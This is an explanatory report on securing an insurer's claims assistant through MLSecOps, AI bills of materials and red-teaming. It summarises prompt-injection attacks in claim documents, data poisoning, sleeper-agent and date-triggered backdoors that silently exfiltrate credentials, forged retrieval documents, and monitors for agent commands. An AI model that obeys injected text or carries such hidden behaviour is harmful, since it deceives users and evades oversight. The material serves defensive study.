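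Developers can also train a filter against attackers that adapt. *WARD* (2026) reports that this kind of training made a guard model for web agents more robust, though the evidence comes from the model's developers. Attackers will also keep improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more capable automated attacker reliably misled models that had seemed robust on public tests.

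### Better filters or fewer permissions?

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should limit what a system can do instead of relying on recognising attacks. It bases this on the history of SQL injection. Programmers defeated SQL injection by changing how programs send queries, so that a database could no longer treat a user's text as a command, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, so the paper recommends having a separate program decide which actions an agent may take.

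*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the strict principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Under this principle, the claims assistant could never pay anyone on its own, because it does little except read untrusted text. The insurer's rule fits reasonably well, because a document can't cause a payment unless a clerk accepts the decision.

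The evidence for restrictions is encouraging but weaker than the argument for them. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, and three that restrict actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, even against adapted attacks. Two of the three, DRIFT and ROPE, are partly their own work. Narisetty and colleagues also tested the third, Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a set of permissions. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% on average, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, they used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they work for a security company. They also warn that most evidence for restrictions comes from fixed sets of attacks, which made filters look stronger than they are.

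Restrictions can also make agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. DRIFT reduced the share that an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Restrictions can also fail when people mix untrusted text with trusted text. Many of these systems trust whatever the user types, so if a clerk pastes a paragraph from a claimant's letter into a request, the system trusts the claimant's words as much as the clerk's.

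Supporters of filters reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, but an attack gets through only if the holes line up. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unskilled attackers, and in their tests PIGuard more than tripled the number of attempts needed for a first successful attack.

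Needing 46 attempts instead of 13 is a real obstacle if the attacker has to file each one as a claim, because 46 strange claims from one policyholder will attract attention, especially if the insurer has a rate limit. But the insurer's base model is public and anyone can download several of these filters, so a fraudster could practise on a home-made copy and file only the claim that works. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate against strong models. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adapting attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

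Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two filters trained on similar attacks tend to miss the same new one, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. Cunningham and colleagues got better results from combining a classifier with a probe than with a second separate classifier, because the probe made different mistakes. A filter has even less in common with a rule that requires a clerk to decide on a payment, since fooling the filter doesn't produce the clerk's decision.

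For payments, then, the case for restrictions is much stronger, and the insurer should treat a filter as an extra alarm. But the assistant has to write letters to claimants, and permission settings can't distinguish a tactful letter from a cruel one, so for letters the insurer needs an output filter, a clerk who reads them, or both.

### Does the loop lower risk?

Several companies sell both red-teaming and fixes for the problems it finds. Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes a feature that turns the results of its red-teaming product into recommended runtime policies. Enkrypt AI's *Generate a guardrail and policy for risk mitigation based on summary* describes a feature that turns red-team results into a system prompt with safety guidelines. The system prompt is the weaker remedy because it cannot force a model to comply. Nasr and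 colleagues found no measurable difference between the attacks that worked on models with defensive prompts and those that worked on the same models without them.

Runtime rules go out of date. If the insurer gives the assistant a refund tool next year, the payment rule won't cover it unless somebody remembers to extend it. Tigera, another security vendor, is therefore too optimistic when it argues that runtime policy doesn't become less effective over time, though its claim that patches to prompts do is well supported.

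Selling both products together is convenient for the customer, but it gives the vendor a reason to look for problems that its guardrail can fix. It also makes success easy to show, because the vendor can find 50 attacks, write rules against them, rerun the same 50 and report that none works any more. That result is little evidence that the guardrail would stop a new attack.

There seems to be no independent study of whether organisations that turn red-team findings into rules suffer fewer or smaller losses than those that don't. Anthropic's work on successive classifiers is perhaps the closest thing, since each new version addressed weaknesses in the one before and then faced new attacks. However, Anthropic ran and reported this work itself.

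To get better evidence about its own system, the insurer could hire a second red team that hasn't seen the first team's findings and have it attack two copies of the assistant, one with the new rules and one without. The testers shouldn't know which copy is which. If they obtain improper payments from both copies about equally often, the rules have stopped only the attacks the insurer already knew about.

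## Whether MLSecOps contains the other two, and what they exchange

Before paying for a second red team, the insurer's managers might reasonably ask whether their MLSecOps programme already includes one. Protect AI's five pillars and OpenSSF's guide can both accommodate inventories and attack tests.

### The case for containment

The argument that MLSecOps contains the other two practices runs like this:

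1. MLSecOps covers every security control in the lifecycle of a machine-learning system.
2. Keeping an inventory of the system's parts and testing the system by attack are both security controls in that lifecycle.
3. So AI bills of materials and AI red-teaming are parts of MLSecOps.

The best support for the view that MLSecOps contains AI bills of materials and AI red-teaming is a table in which OpenSSF matches tools to its nine stages. CycloneDX, a format for bills of materials, appears in six of them: planning, data engineering, pipeline development, continuous integration, continuous deployment and continuous training. Garak, which sends a model stored attacks, appears under model serving, but according to OpenSSF's guide, teams can also use it before deployment. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which measures how easily attackers can evade or poison a model, appears under experimentation.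 Giskard, which can repeat the same tests for robustness, bias and privacy leaks after each retraining, appears under pipeline development.

An insurer that followed this guide would keep bills and attack its own models, and would reasonably call all of it MLSecOps.

The table is weaker evidence for AI bills of materials than it first appears, though. The same guide, which OpenSSF published in August 2025, states that CycloneDX "does not yet cover key components on machine learning pipelines". But CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, released two years earlier, and the guide also recommends CycloneDX for making datasets and model files visible. OpenSSF may have meant pipelines rather than models, since it asks for extensions to represent workflows and model lifecycles. Either way, it seems to have had a list of software packages in mind for most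 of those six stages.

The table also lists garak, but not CycloneDX, under model serving, so that stage includes attacks but no inventory. This may be an oversight, since OpenSSF says its lists are incomplete. But an insurer that followed the table literally would attack the live assistant without a current list of its parts.

### Where the argument breaks

MLSecOps applies to every stage of the pipeline, but it does not include every control. OpenSSF wants security in each stage, and it describes MLSecOps as an extra layer on top of the security an organisation already has. A rule that two managers must approve any large bank transfer protects the insurer from a misbehaving assistant, but it belongs to the finance department. Other controls belong to other companies. The base model's maker decides how to screen its training text, and nothing in the insurer's pipeline can change that.

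The claim that MLSecOps contains AI bills of materials and AI red-teaming is closer to true under Protect AI's wider definition, whose pillars include supply chains, provenance and adversarial attacks. But that conclusion depends on how one vendor defines the term.

The claim about inventories and tests also has problems. Suppose a small broker licenses the finished claims assistant from the insurer. The broker trains no models and has no pipeline, but it can demand a bill of materials and search that bill when it hears about a flawed library. If the insurer refused, the broker could write a partial bill itself.

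Outsiders can red-team a system too. The people who competed on Gray Swan's platform didn't know which model they were attacking or how its maker had trained it. Much red-teaming also has little to do with security. Microsoft's team counted the men and women in pictures of bosses, and the insurer would check for cruel letters to bereaved customers. Neither test involves an attacker, so they belong to MLSecOps only if security includes fairness and courtesy.

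MLSecOps contains the other two in the sense that a well-run programme includes bills of materials and attacks on its own system. Wiring is part of building a house in the same sense, although electricians also work on houses they didn't build. But not every AI bill of materials or red-team exercise is part of MLSecOps.

Managers can pay for routine attack tests from the MLSecOps budget. But an MLSecOps product may not satisfy a customer who wants an AI bill of materials, and it may not replace independent testers.

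| | MLSecOps | AI bill of materials | AI red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The pipeline that builds and runs the system | The system's parts and their origins | The system's behaviour under attack |
| Question answered | Does every step have a working control? | What is in the system, and where did it come from? | What can an attacker make the system do? |
| Output | Enforced checks, logs, approved releases | A machine-readable record | Findings and attack success rates |
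| Timing | Continuous | At each release, and when a part changes | Before release, and after changes that matter |
| Owner | The team that runs the pipeline | The supplier, or a buyer who has to write one | Testers who preferably didn't build the system |
| Typical failure | Someone with a valid login does harm within the rules | Entries are blank, vague or out of date | The attacks are weak, or the system has changed since |

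### What the law requires

European law places related duties on different companies, which gives another way to test whether the practices are distinct. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Cyber Resilience Act requires MLSecOps by name.

The AI Act's longest list of duties concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, the provider must write technical documentation before such a system goes into service and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include the system's version, any third-party pre-trained systems and how the provider modified them, the provenance of the training data, the cybersecurity measures, and dated and signed test reports.

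An AI bill of materials could supply many of the entries about models and data that Annex IV requires, but not the explanation of the provider's design choices or the assessment of human oversight. Annex IV doesn't require hashes or a machine-readable format, so a provider could comply with a PDF that software can't search. Under *Article 11*, the European Commission may amend Annex IV to keep up with technical progress, so it could presumably add hashes without a new law.

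The security requirements in the European Commission's *Article 15* come closest to describing MLSecOps. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Providers of systems that keep learning must also address feedback loops, such as the assistant's own drafts becoming training data. The article doesn't mention red-teaming, but a provider would struggle to show that its system resists attacks without testing it against some.

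The Act does explicitly require adversarial testing from one group, the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must conduct and document these tests to find and reduce systemic risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives the thresholds. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, though that threshold is under review.

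The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that all providers of general-purpose models must document them to some extent. But the Act exempts freely licensed models with public weights from much of this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so the insurer may get little documentation from the maker of its open-weight model.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to write an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the components that the product uses directly. They don't have to publish it. The Act defines an SBOM in terms of a product's software and doesn't mention model weights or training data, so a manufacturer could probably comply without an AI bill of materials.

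*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, so many older articles give dates that are now wrong. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also gives the later date for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

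| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model | Providers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for open ones | 2 August 2025 |
| Conduct and document adversarial testing | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Document and secure the system | Providers of stand-alone high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Document and secure the system | Providers of high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
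| Write an SBOM | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | 11 December 2027 |

The insurer probably has none of these duties for its claims assistant. The high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not settling windscreen claims. A little fine-tuning is unlikely to make the insurer the provider of a general-purpose model, and the insurer uses the assistant itself rather than selling it. If it adapted the same base model to price health insurance, it would have to meet the documentation and security requirements starting in December 2027. Even then, it would have no duty to write an AI bill of materials and no explicit duty to red-team.

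Those practices, the G7's minimum elements and OpenSSF's nine stages are all voluntary for most companies. CycloneDX recommends using its AI bills as evidence for audits under both EU laws, which is sensible given how much the contents overlap.

The legal test mostly supports treating the practices as distinct, since the law can require an SBOM from a camera maker and adversarial tests from an AI developer without requiring both from either. This is only moderate evidence, because legislators divide duties for political reasons as well as conceptual ones. Also, for high-risk systems, Annex IV requires a single set of documents to cover the components, the security measures and the test reports. A regulator can make sense of those documents only if they all describe the same system.

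### What passes between them

The insurer's red team can use the bill of materials as a target list. The data-flow entry shows how a stranger's text can reach the model, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives input endpoints and web searches as examples of what to list there. The list of tools shows what a successful attack could do, and the model's ancestry suggests which known attacks to try first. The security-controls entry names the filters the testers have to get past.

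A fraudster could use the same bill too. If it lists the insurer's input filter, he knows which filter to practise on. The insurer could give its testers the full bill and remove the security entries from the customers' copy, but honest customers would then know less about what protects them.

The testers can also correct the bill. For example, they might upload a photograph of a handwritten note and find that the assistant quotes the note in its reply. They could then trace the text to a character-recognition service that a developer added in August without updating the bill. Checking the bill's signature would not have revealed the missing service, because the signature on the outdated bill would still have been valid.

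Findings then go into the bill. For the hidden instruction that caused a £180 payment, the insurer would update three of the G7's elements:

- *Vulnerability referencing* would link to a description of the weakness, so that anyone considering the same model for a similar job can see the risk. A public vulnerability database may have no entry for "obeys hidden text in repair estimates", so the insurer would have to keep its own record.
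- *Security metrics* would give the result of six improper payments in 200 attempts, with a link to the red team's report for the conditions of the test.
- *Security controls* would include the new rule that the payment tool checks for a clerk's decision.

If the weakness comes from the base model, its maker should know too. Another G7 element links to the producer's security.txt file, a standard page listing where to report security flaws.

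The pipeline determines when people or programs repeat this work. The insurer's build system can generate a new bill whenever it packages a model, and block a release if the bill's hash doesn't match the file. It can also run the regression suite and block the release if an old attack succeeds. If OpenSSF's signed test results also covered this suite, a team couldn't pass off last quarter's result as this quarter's.

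OpenSSF also maintains GUAC, a tool that gathers security records about software into one searchable graph. OpenSSF suggests using it to trace a bad prediction to the dataset behind it, and to identify which models need retraining when a data source is found to be malicious. If the red team noticed that the assistant approves nearly anything from one repair shop, staff could use GUAC to trace this to the forged claims and find the other models derived from them. The pipeline would then retrain those models, write new bills of materials and run the attacks again. OpenSSF gives no evidence of how well GUAC's tracing works in practice.

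### Why a finding needs a hash

Suppose the red team attacks the July model, whose hash begins 9c41, and reports improper payments in six of 200 attempts. In October the pipeline retrains the model, producing a file whose hash begins c7d2. If the report identifies the model only as "the claims assistant", a manager who reads it in November will think it describes the system now in use. Nobody knows whether the October model is safer or easier to trick.

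A version name isn't always enough to identify the exact model a report covers. CycloneDX notes that on a hub such as Hugging Face, a model's "version" can be a commit hash, a tag or a branch. Only the commit hash reliably identifies an exact state of the repository, so a report on "the main branch" may no longer describe the model once the branch is updated.

Even a commit hash may not be specific enough. In one of CycloneDX's examples, a repository holds four compressed versions of the same Qwen model, which store the weights at different levels of precision but share a commit hash. A red team might attack the most precise version while the insurer, to save money, deploys the least precise one, and both could truthfully cite the same commit. The red team's report therefore needs to include the hash of the file the team attacked.

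The hash of the weights can't identify a configuration by itself, though. When the engineers added the payment rule, they changed the payment tool and left the model alone, so the system had the same weights before and after the fix. The insurer could deal with this by hashing each part that affects behaviour and then hashing the list of results:

Configuration hash = hash of (weights, system prompt, filter settings, tool permissions, software versions)

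A change to any of these produces a different configuration hash. The deployment system can compare the hash in the test report with the hash of what it is about to release, and stop the release if they differ. The insurer should also keep the separate hashes so it can identify what changed.

The policy documents are harder to handle because staff may edit them every day. If the insurer includes them in the hash, each edit makes the earlier test results out of date. Recording the date of the document store instead is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves a gap because a policy document can also contain an injected instruction. With a hosted model, the insurer would have to record the vendor's version label and the date, and repeat a few attacks each week to detect unannounced changes.

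Annex IV's dated and signed test reports help identify which configuration was tested. The date is enough if the insurer's deployment log reliably shows what was running that day, but a hash identifies the configuration without relying on the log.

### What should trigger a new test

Peterson recommends red-teaming before a model's release and during fine-tuning. This schedule covers changes to the model, but people can also make the claims assistant easier to attack without changing the model.

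| Change | What to update in the bill | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, replaced or compressed model | Model hash, ancestry, datasets | The whole suite, plus new manual attacks |
| Edited system prompt | The prompt's hash, in a general field | The whole suite |
| New tool or wider permission | Tools and data flow | Manual attacks aimed at the new power |
| New source of documents | Data flow | Hidden instructions that arrive by that route |
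| New or changed filter | Security controls | Attacks the old filter stopped, and harmless cases |
| Updated software package | Package version and hash | A vulnerability scan and a short suite |
| New kind of attack, or an incident elsewhere | Known vulnerabilities, if the attack works | Attacks of that kind |

The last row is the easiest to miss because the insurer's system hasn't changed, so no hash will differ. Someone has to read the security news and start the test by hand.

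Some changes affect how much damage an attack does but not how often it succeeds. If the insurer raised the payment limit from £200 to £2,000, the red team might still succeed in 3% of attempts, but the average loss per attempt could rise from £6 to £60. The insurer should then review the old findings, since a weakness it once accepted may no longer be tolerable.

The short suite also needs enough attempts to detect a problem. If a change brought back a 3% attack success rate, 20 independent attempts would miss it 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), and 100 would miss it about 5% of the time. Running 100 automated attacks on a test copy might take an hour, which is acceptable for a weekly package update. A three-week manual campaign is too slow for weekly updates, so the insurer should save it for new models, new tools and new routes for documents.

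Security patches need an exception. If researchers find a severe flaw in the library that loads the model, the insurer should install the fix once it passes the short test suite and run any longer tests later. The known flaw is a bigger danger than the small chance that the patch has changed how the assistant responds to a repair estimate.

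## Hard cases that show overlaps and gaps

Retesting after every change protects the insurer only if it notices the change and its tests can find the fault. In the five cases below, the insurer runs its pipeline carefully, keeps a good bill of materials and hires capable testers, but the claims assistant is still unsafe.

### A backdoor that the real producer signed

Suppose the base model contains a backdoor when its maker releases it. The signature is valid, the hash matches and the bill of materials is accurate. The red team doesn't know the trigger, so its 200 attempts to cause an improper payment almost certainly don't include it.

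The maker may be innocent, because someone else could have poisoned the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although these documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the researchers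 increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The insurer therefore can't rely on many honest claims to dilute a few hundred forged ones.

The study doesn't show that such a backdoor would reach a finished product. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

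The best-known evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, and that adversarial training made it harder to detect. But Hubinger and colleagues didn't plant their backdoors during the models' original training, so their result doesn't settle whether 250 poisoned web pages would have a lasting effect.

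A dishonest publisher has a much easier job. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight agents on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned one had a system date of 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server. The agents behaved normally when the date was earlier. With a 2026 date, they sent the extra command in at least 99.6% of requests and never mentioned it in their replies. The larger agents matched the original model's average score on 18 standard benchmarks, so an insurer that chose a model by its scores would have had no warning.

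None of these backdoors worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. That is three times the number in the gibberish experiment, so the number needed probably depends on what the model has to learn. A fraud ring would struggle to file 750 claims containing the same odd phrase, but a publisher can simply generate the examples.

### Looking for a trigger nobody knows

Bullwinkel and Severi's team at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

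1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it write freely under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer, and the model largely ignores it when processing the rest of the prompt.
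4. It reports a backdoor if any of the ten best candidates clearly changes what the model writes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce one fixed sentence, and five of six that make a model write insecure code. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends its scanner as one of several layers of defence. The scanner needs the weight files, so it can't examine a hosted model, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Many of the backdoors also responded to fragments of their trigger, which made them easier to find, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

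Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, rather than relying on memorisation. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns only the normal behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and see where the calculations differ most. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also stand out, which gives an investigator a clue.

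They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for each of eight backdoored models. On the simpler of their two measures, where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. The result is promising, but the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. They also found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own, so Microsoft's 88% detection rate may not hold for backdoors that other people build.

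Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their methods the harmful action and tried to find the trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, in some networks, a trainer can hide a backdoor that no test of the weights can reliably detect, however much computing power the tester has. The trainer chooses first-layer weights that look almost exactly like honestly generated random numbers. This gives the trainer a secret pattern that, when added to any input, changes the input greatly but hardly changes the output.

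This proof covers feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer and some other restrictions. It doesn't cover the claims assistant's language model or a backdoor in which a phrase sets off a payment. But it does show that access to all the weights isn't always enough to detect a backdoor.

### What the insurer can do about the backdoor

The insurer's payment rule would take effect first, by holding any payment on a claim that no clerk has accepted. The bill of materials helps only after somebody reports the backdoor, when it identifies every model derived from the base model.

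The red team can rerun its tests with different system dates, which takes little effort and would expose an agent like those of Pallakonda and colleagues. It can also raise the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. At a high temperature, one of their agents sent the malicious command in about 1.3% of requests without the trigger. If requests are independent, 300 ordinary ones would produce the command at least once about 98% of the time. A hardened version sent it in about 0.7% of requests, so the same test would catch it roughly 86% of the time. Someone has to inspect the commands, though, because the agent's written replies look normal.

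Pallakonda and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier screens all commands and passes the suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious command and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But the malicious commands were all the same upload, so the test is weak evidence about other attacks. If the claims assistant makes 1,500 tool calls a day, that false-alarm rate would hold up about 26 legitimate calls daily.

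None of the three practices covers a backdoor that affects only the assistant's judgement. Suppose a certain phrase in a repair estimate makes the assistant draft a well-argued approval. The assistant makes no unusual tool call, the clerk agrees with the draft, and the payment passes every rule.

### A hosted model that changes under the same name

Suppose the assistant uses a hosted model instead, and the provider alters it without changing its name. The bill of materials still lists the correct name. The insurer's pipeline detects no change, so it doesn't start any tests, and the red team's report still appears to describe the current system.

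Providers have ordinary reasons to do this. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions safety updates, lower costs and infrastructure changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a busy provider might send some requests to a different version of the model, and that a dishonest one might substitute a cheaper model and charge the full price.

A customer without inside access can look for changes to a model by sending it the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. Because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, the comparison has to be statistical. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test of whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. Later methods are much cheaper and more sensitive.

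Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and track the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens. This can detect one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses only the model's ordinary output. It relies on prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model can change which one it gives. The researchers ran this method on 131 services from 34 providers.

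Resellers are a separate problem because they may never have served the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers with the official services and found, for example, that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge, including ones it reliably gets wrong. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It requires access to a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, which the insurer has when it suspects a reseller but not when the official provider changes its own model. In that case, the insurer would have to compare current answers with ones it saved earlier.

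*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The insurer could make this harder by using prompts that look like real claims.

These tests detect a change but don't show whether it matters. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also flag many harmless updates. An update that improves a model overall can make it worse at a particular task, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, so a provider's better benchmark scores don't rule out a problem. The paper concludes that "detection alone is not governance". The insurer should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. For instance, a clerk could release every payment by hand until the assistant has passed the regression suite again.

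A nightly change test would therefore detect the change first. Before it runs, a model that nobody at the insurer has tested could process up to a day's claims, perhaps 500 documents.

The insurer can reduce surprises by choosing a model version with a fixed date in its name, but these versions are eventually retired too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stated minimum notice for retiring a generally available model is six months, but that it gave three for a dated version of GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that the model would shut down on 14 January 2027.

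A fixed version doesn't keep everything the same either. OpenAI has changed how it serves models without changing the models themselves, and Anthropic's promise of stability doesn't cover its infrastructure. *Auditing a Moving Target* found no document showing that such changes had affected the models in its study, so they are only a possible cause of altered behaviour. OpenAI's terms also allow it to update its services. A customer can leave if an update materially reduces what the services do, but this right is of little use to an insurer that can't tell what changed.

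### A tool that the assistant finds while running

The bill of materials can go out of date within minutes, without anyone at the insurer doing anything. Suppose it lists the assistant's document search and payment tool when a claim arrives for an unusual car. The assistant connects to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents and describes each one in words the model can read. It finds a price lookup for car parts that isn't on the bill, sends it the details of the claim and uses the answer.

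The new tool poses several risks. Its description could contain an injected instruction, it receives personal data, and it could return inflated prices for one supplier's parts. Its operator could also replace it later with a different program under the same name.

Radanliev and colleagues argue that an AI bill of materials has to track outside services and agents' decisions while a system runs. Their own system records the model's state before, during and after a job, notes each software package the job loads, and uses hashes to link the results to the record. However, they tested it on a program that predicts cancer patients' outcomes and doesn't search for tools. The test indicates that a bill can track a running program, but doesn't show whether it can track an agent. For a remote tool, the insurer could record the address, the description and the replies, but not the code, because the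 code runs on someone else's machine.

A live bill would also record the first bad call but not prevent it. The better control is a gateway, a program between the assistant and all outside tools that rejects any tool not on an approved list. The insurer can use the bill as that list, so staff have to add a tool to the bill before it will work. The gateway can also store a hash of each tool's description and reject the tool if the description changes.

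This makes the assistant less useful, since finding a tool for an unusual car was quite clever. If approval takes three weeks, staff will probably look up prices on their own phones. The insurer could let the assistant use unlisted tools for general questions, such as the price of a headlamp, provided the gateway removes claimants' details and the assistant can't pay anyone based only on the answer.

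The red team can't test every combination in advance, because even ten optional tools give 1,024 possible sets. But it can set up its own hostile tool server and see how the assistant responds when a tool returns false information, asks for personal data or issues instructions. A gap remains when the operator of an approved tool changes the program without changing its description. The insurer would have to monitor the tool's answers over time, as it does with a hosted model.

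### Two safe parts that make an unsafe pair

Suppose the insurer adds a tool that updates customers' contact and bank details from their letters. The testers use a forged letter to change a customer's bank details, but they rate this as minor because the tool moves no money and a clerk can reverse the change. The payment tool has also passed its own tests.

A fraudster now writes in another claimant's name and gives a new account number. The assistant updates the record. When the clerk accepts the genuine claim, the payment tool checks that the payee's name matches and sends the money to the fraudster.

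The bill lists both tools and their versions correctly. Its data-flow entry would reveal the connection if the bill's author had recorded that one tool writes to the customer record and the other reads from it. Scanning each part separately wouldn't reveal it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which examines a model but not the agent's external memory or the software that runs the agent.

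Threat modelling should come first, when the insurer adds the new tool, because someone who traces a payment from claim to bank will ask where the account number comes from. If nobody asks, a red team that attacks the whole system still has a good chance of finding the flaw. CAISI's testers found the attack on ChatGPT Agent this way. According to *Towards Secure MLOps*, most earlier surveys treat each phase of the lifecycle as independent, although early design decisions affect later risks.

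The repair is simple. The clerk's decision should include the account number, and the payment tool should hold any payment to a different one.

Finding the next such pair takes more work. The eight parts of the original assistant form 28 pairs, which a few people could discuss in a morning, but sixty software packages form 1,770 pairs. The insurer can shorten the list by checking only pairs where one part writes something that the other trusts, but it may still miss a chain of three or four steps that are each harmless on their own.

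### A forged document in the search store

A week after release, an employee receives an email that seems to come from head office, with a file called "Windscreen guidance, revised". According to the file, claims under £200 no longer need a photograph. The employee adds it to the document store, and the assistant starts approving windscreen claims without photographs.

A fraudster needs to plant far fewer documents in the store than in the training data. The gibberish backdoor required 250 training documents, but one document in the store may be enough, because the assistant reads it whenever a claim matches its subject.

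The weights, the system prompt and the tools still match their hashes. The bill correctly describes the document store as it was on 1 July, and the red team tested that version. An injection filter finds nothing, because the file contains no instruction to the assistant, only a false statement about the policy. The payment rule also fails, because the clerk sees an official-looking clause that supports the assistant's draft and accepts the claim.

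Only control over the document store would take effect before the first bad decision. OpenSSF's trust levels for training data would also work for the document store. The insurer could require a second person to confirm each new policy document with the department that supposedly wrote it.

If both people miss the forgery, a nightly check might catch it. The insurer could keep 50 made-up claims with known correct outcomes, including a windscreen claim with no photograph, and run them through the live assistant with the payment tool disconnected. A wrong outcome could also come from a change to a hosted model, so the insurer should look at the log of new documents before blaming the provider.

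A forged document is easier to remove than a backdoor, since staff can delete it without retraining anything. But they also have to find the decisions it influenced. If the assistant handles 500 documents a day and the forgery stays in the store for ten days, staff might have to recheck 5,000 documents. The forgery could stay there for months if its false clause concerns something that none of the 50 test claims covers. If the assistant logs which policy documents it reads for each claim, staff can review only the claims for which it read the forged one.

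### Nobody looked, nobody could tell, nobody was responsible

The gaps in these cases have three causes. Sometimes an ordinary check would have found the fault, but nobody looked. Sometimes no available test would have found it. And sometimes a check existed, but nobody was responsible for running it or acting on the result.

| Gap | Cause | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor that depends on the date | Nobody looked | Tests with other dates |
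| A backdoor with an unknown trigger that affects only judgement | Nobody could tell | New research |
| A provider's unannounced update | Nobody was responsible | A duty to disclose changes, and a nightly test with a named owner |
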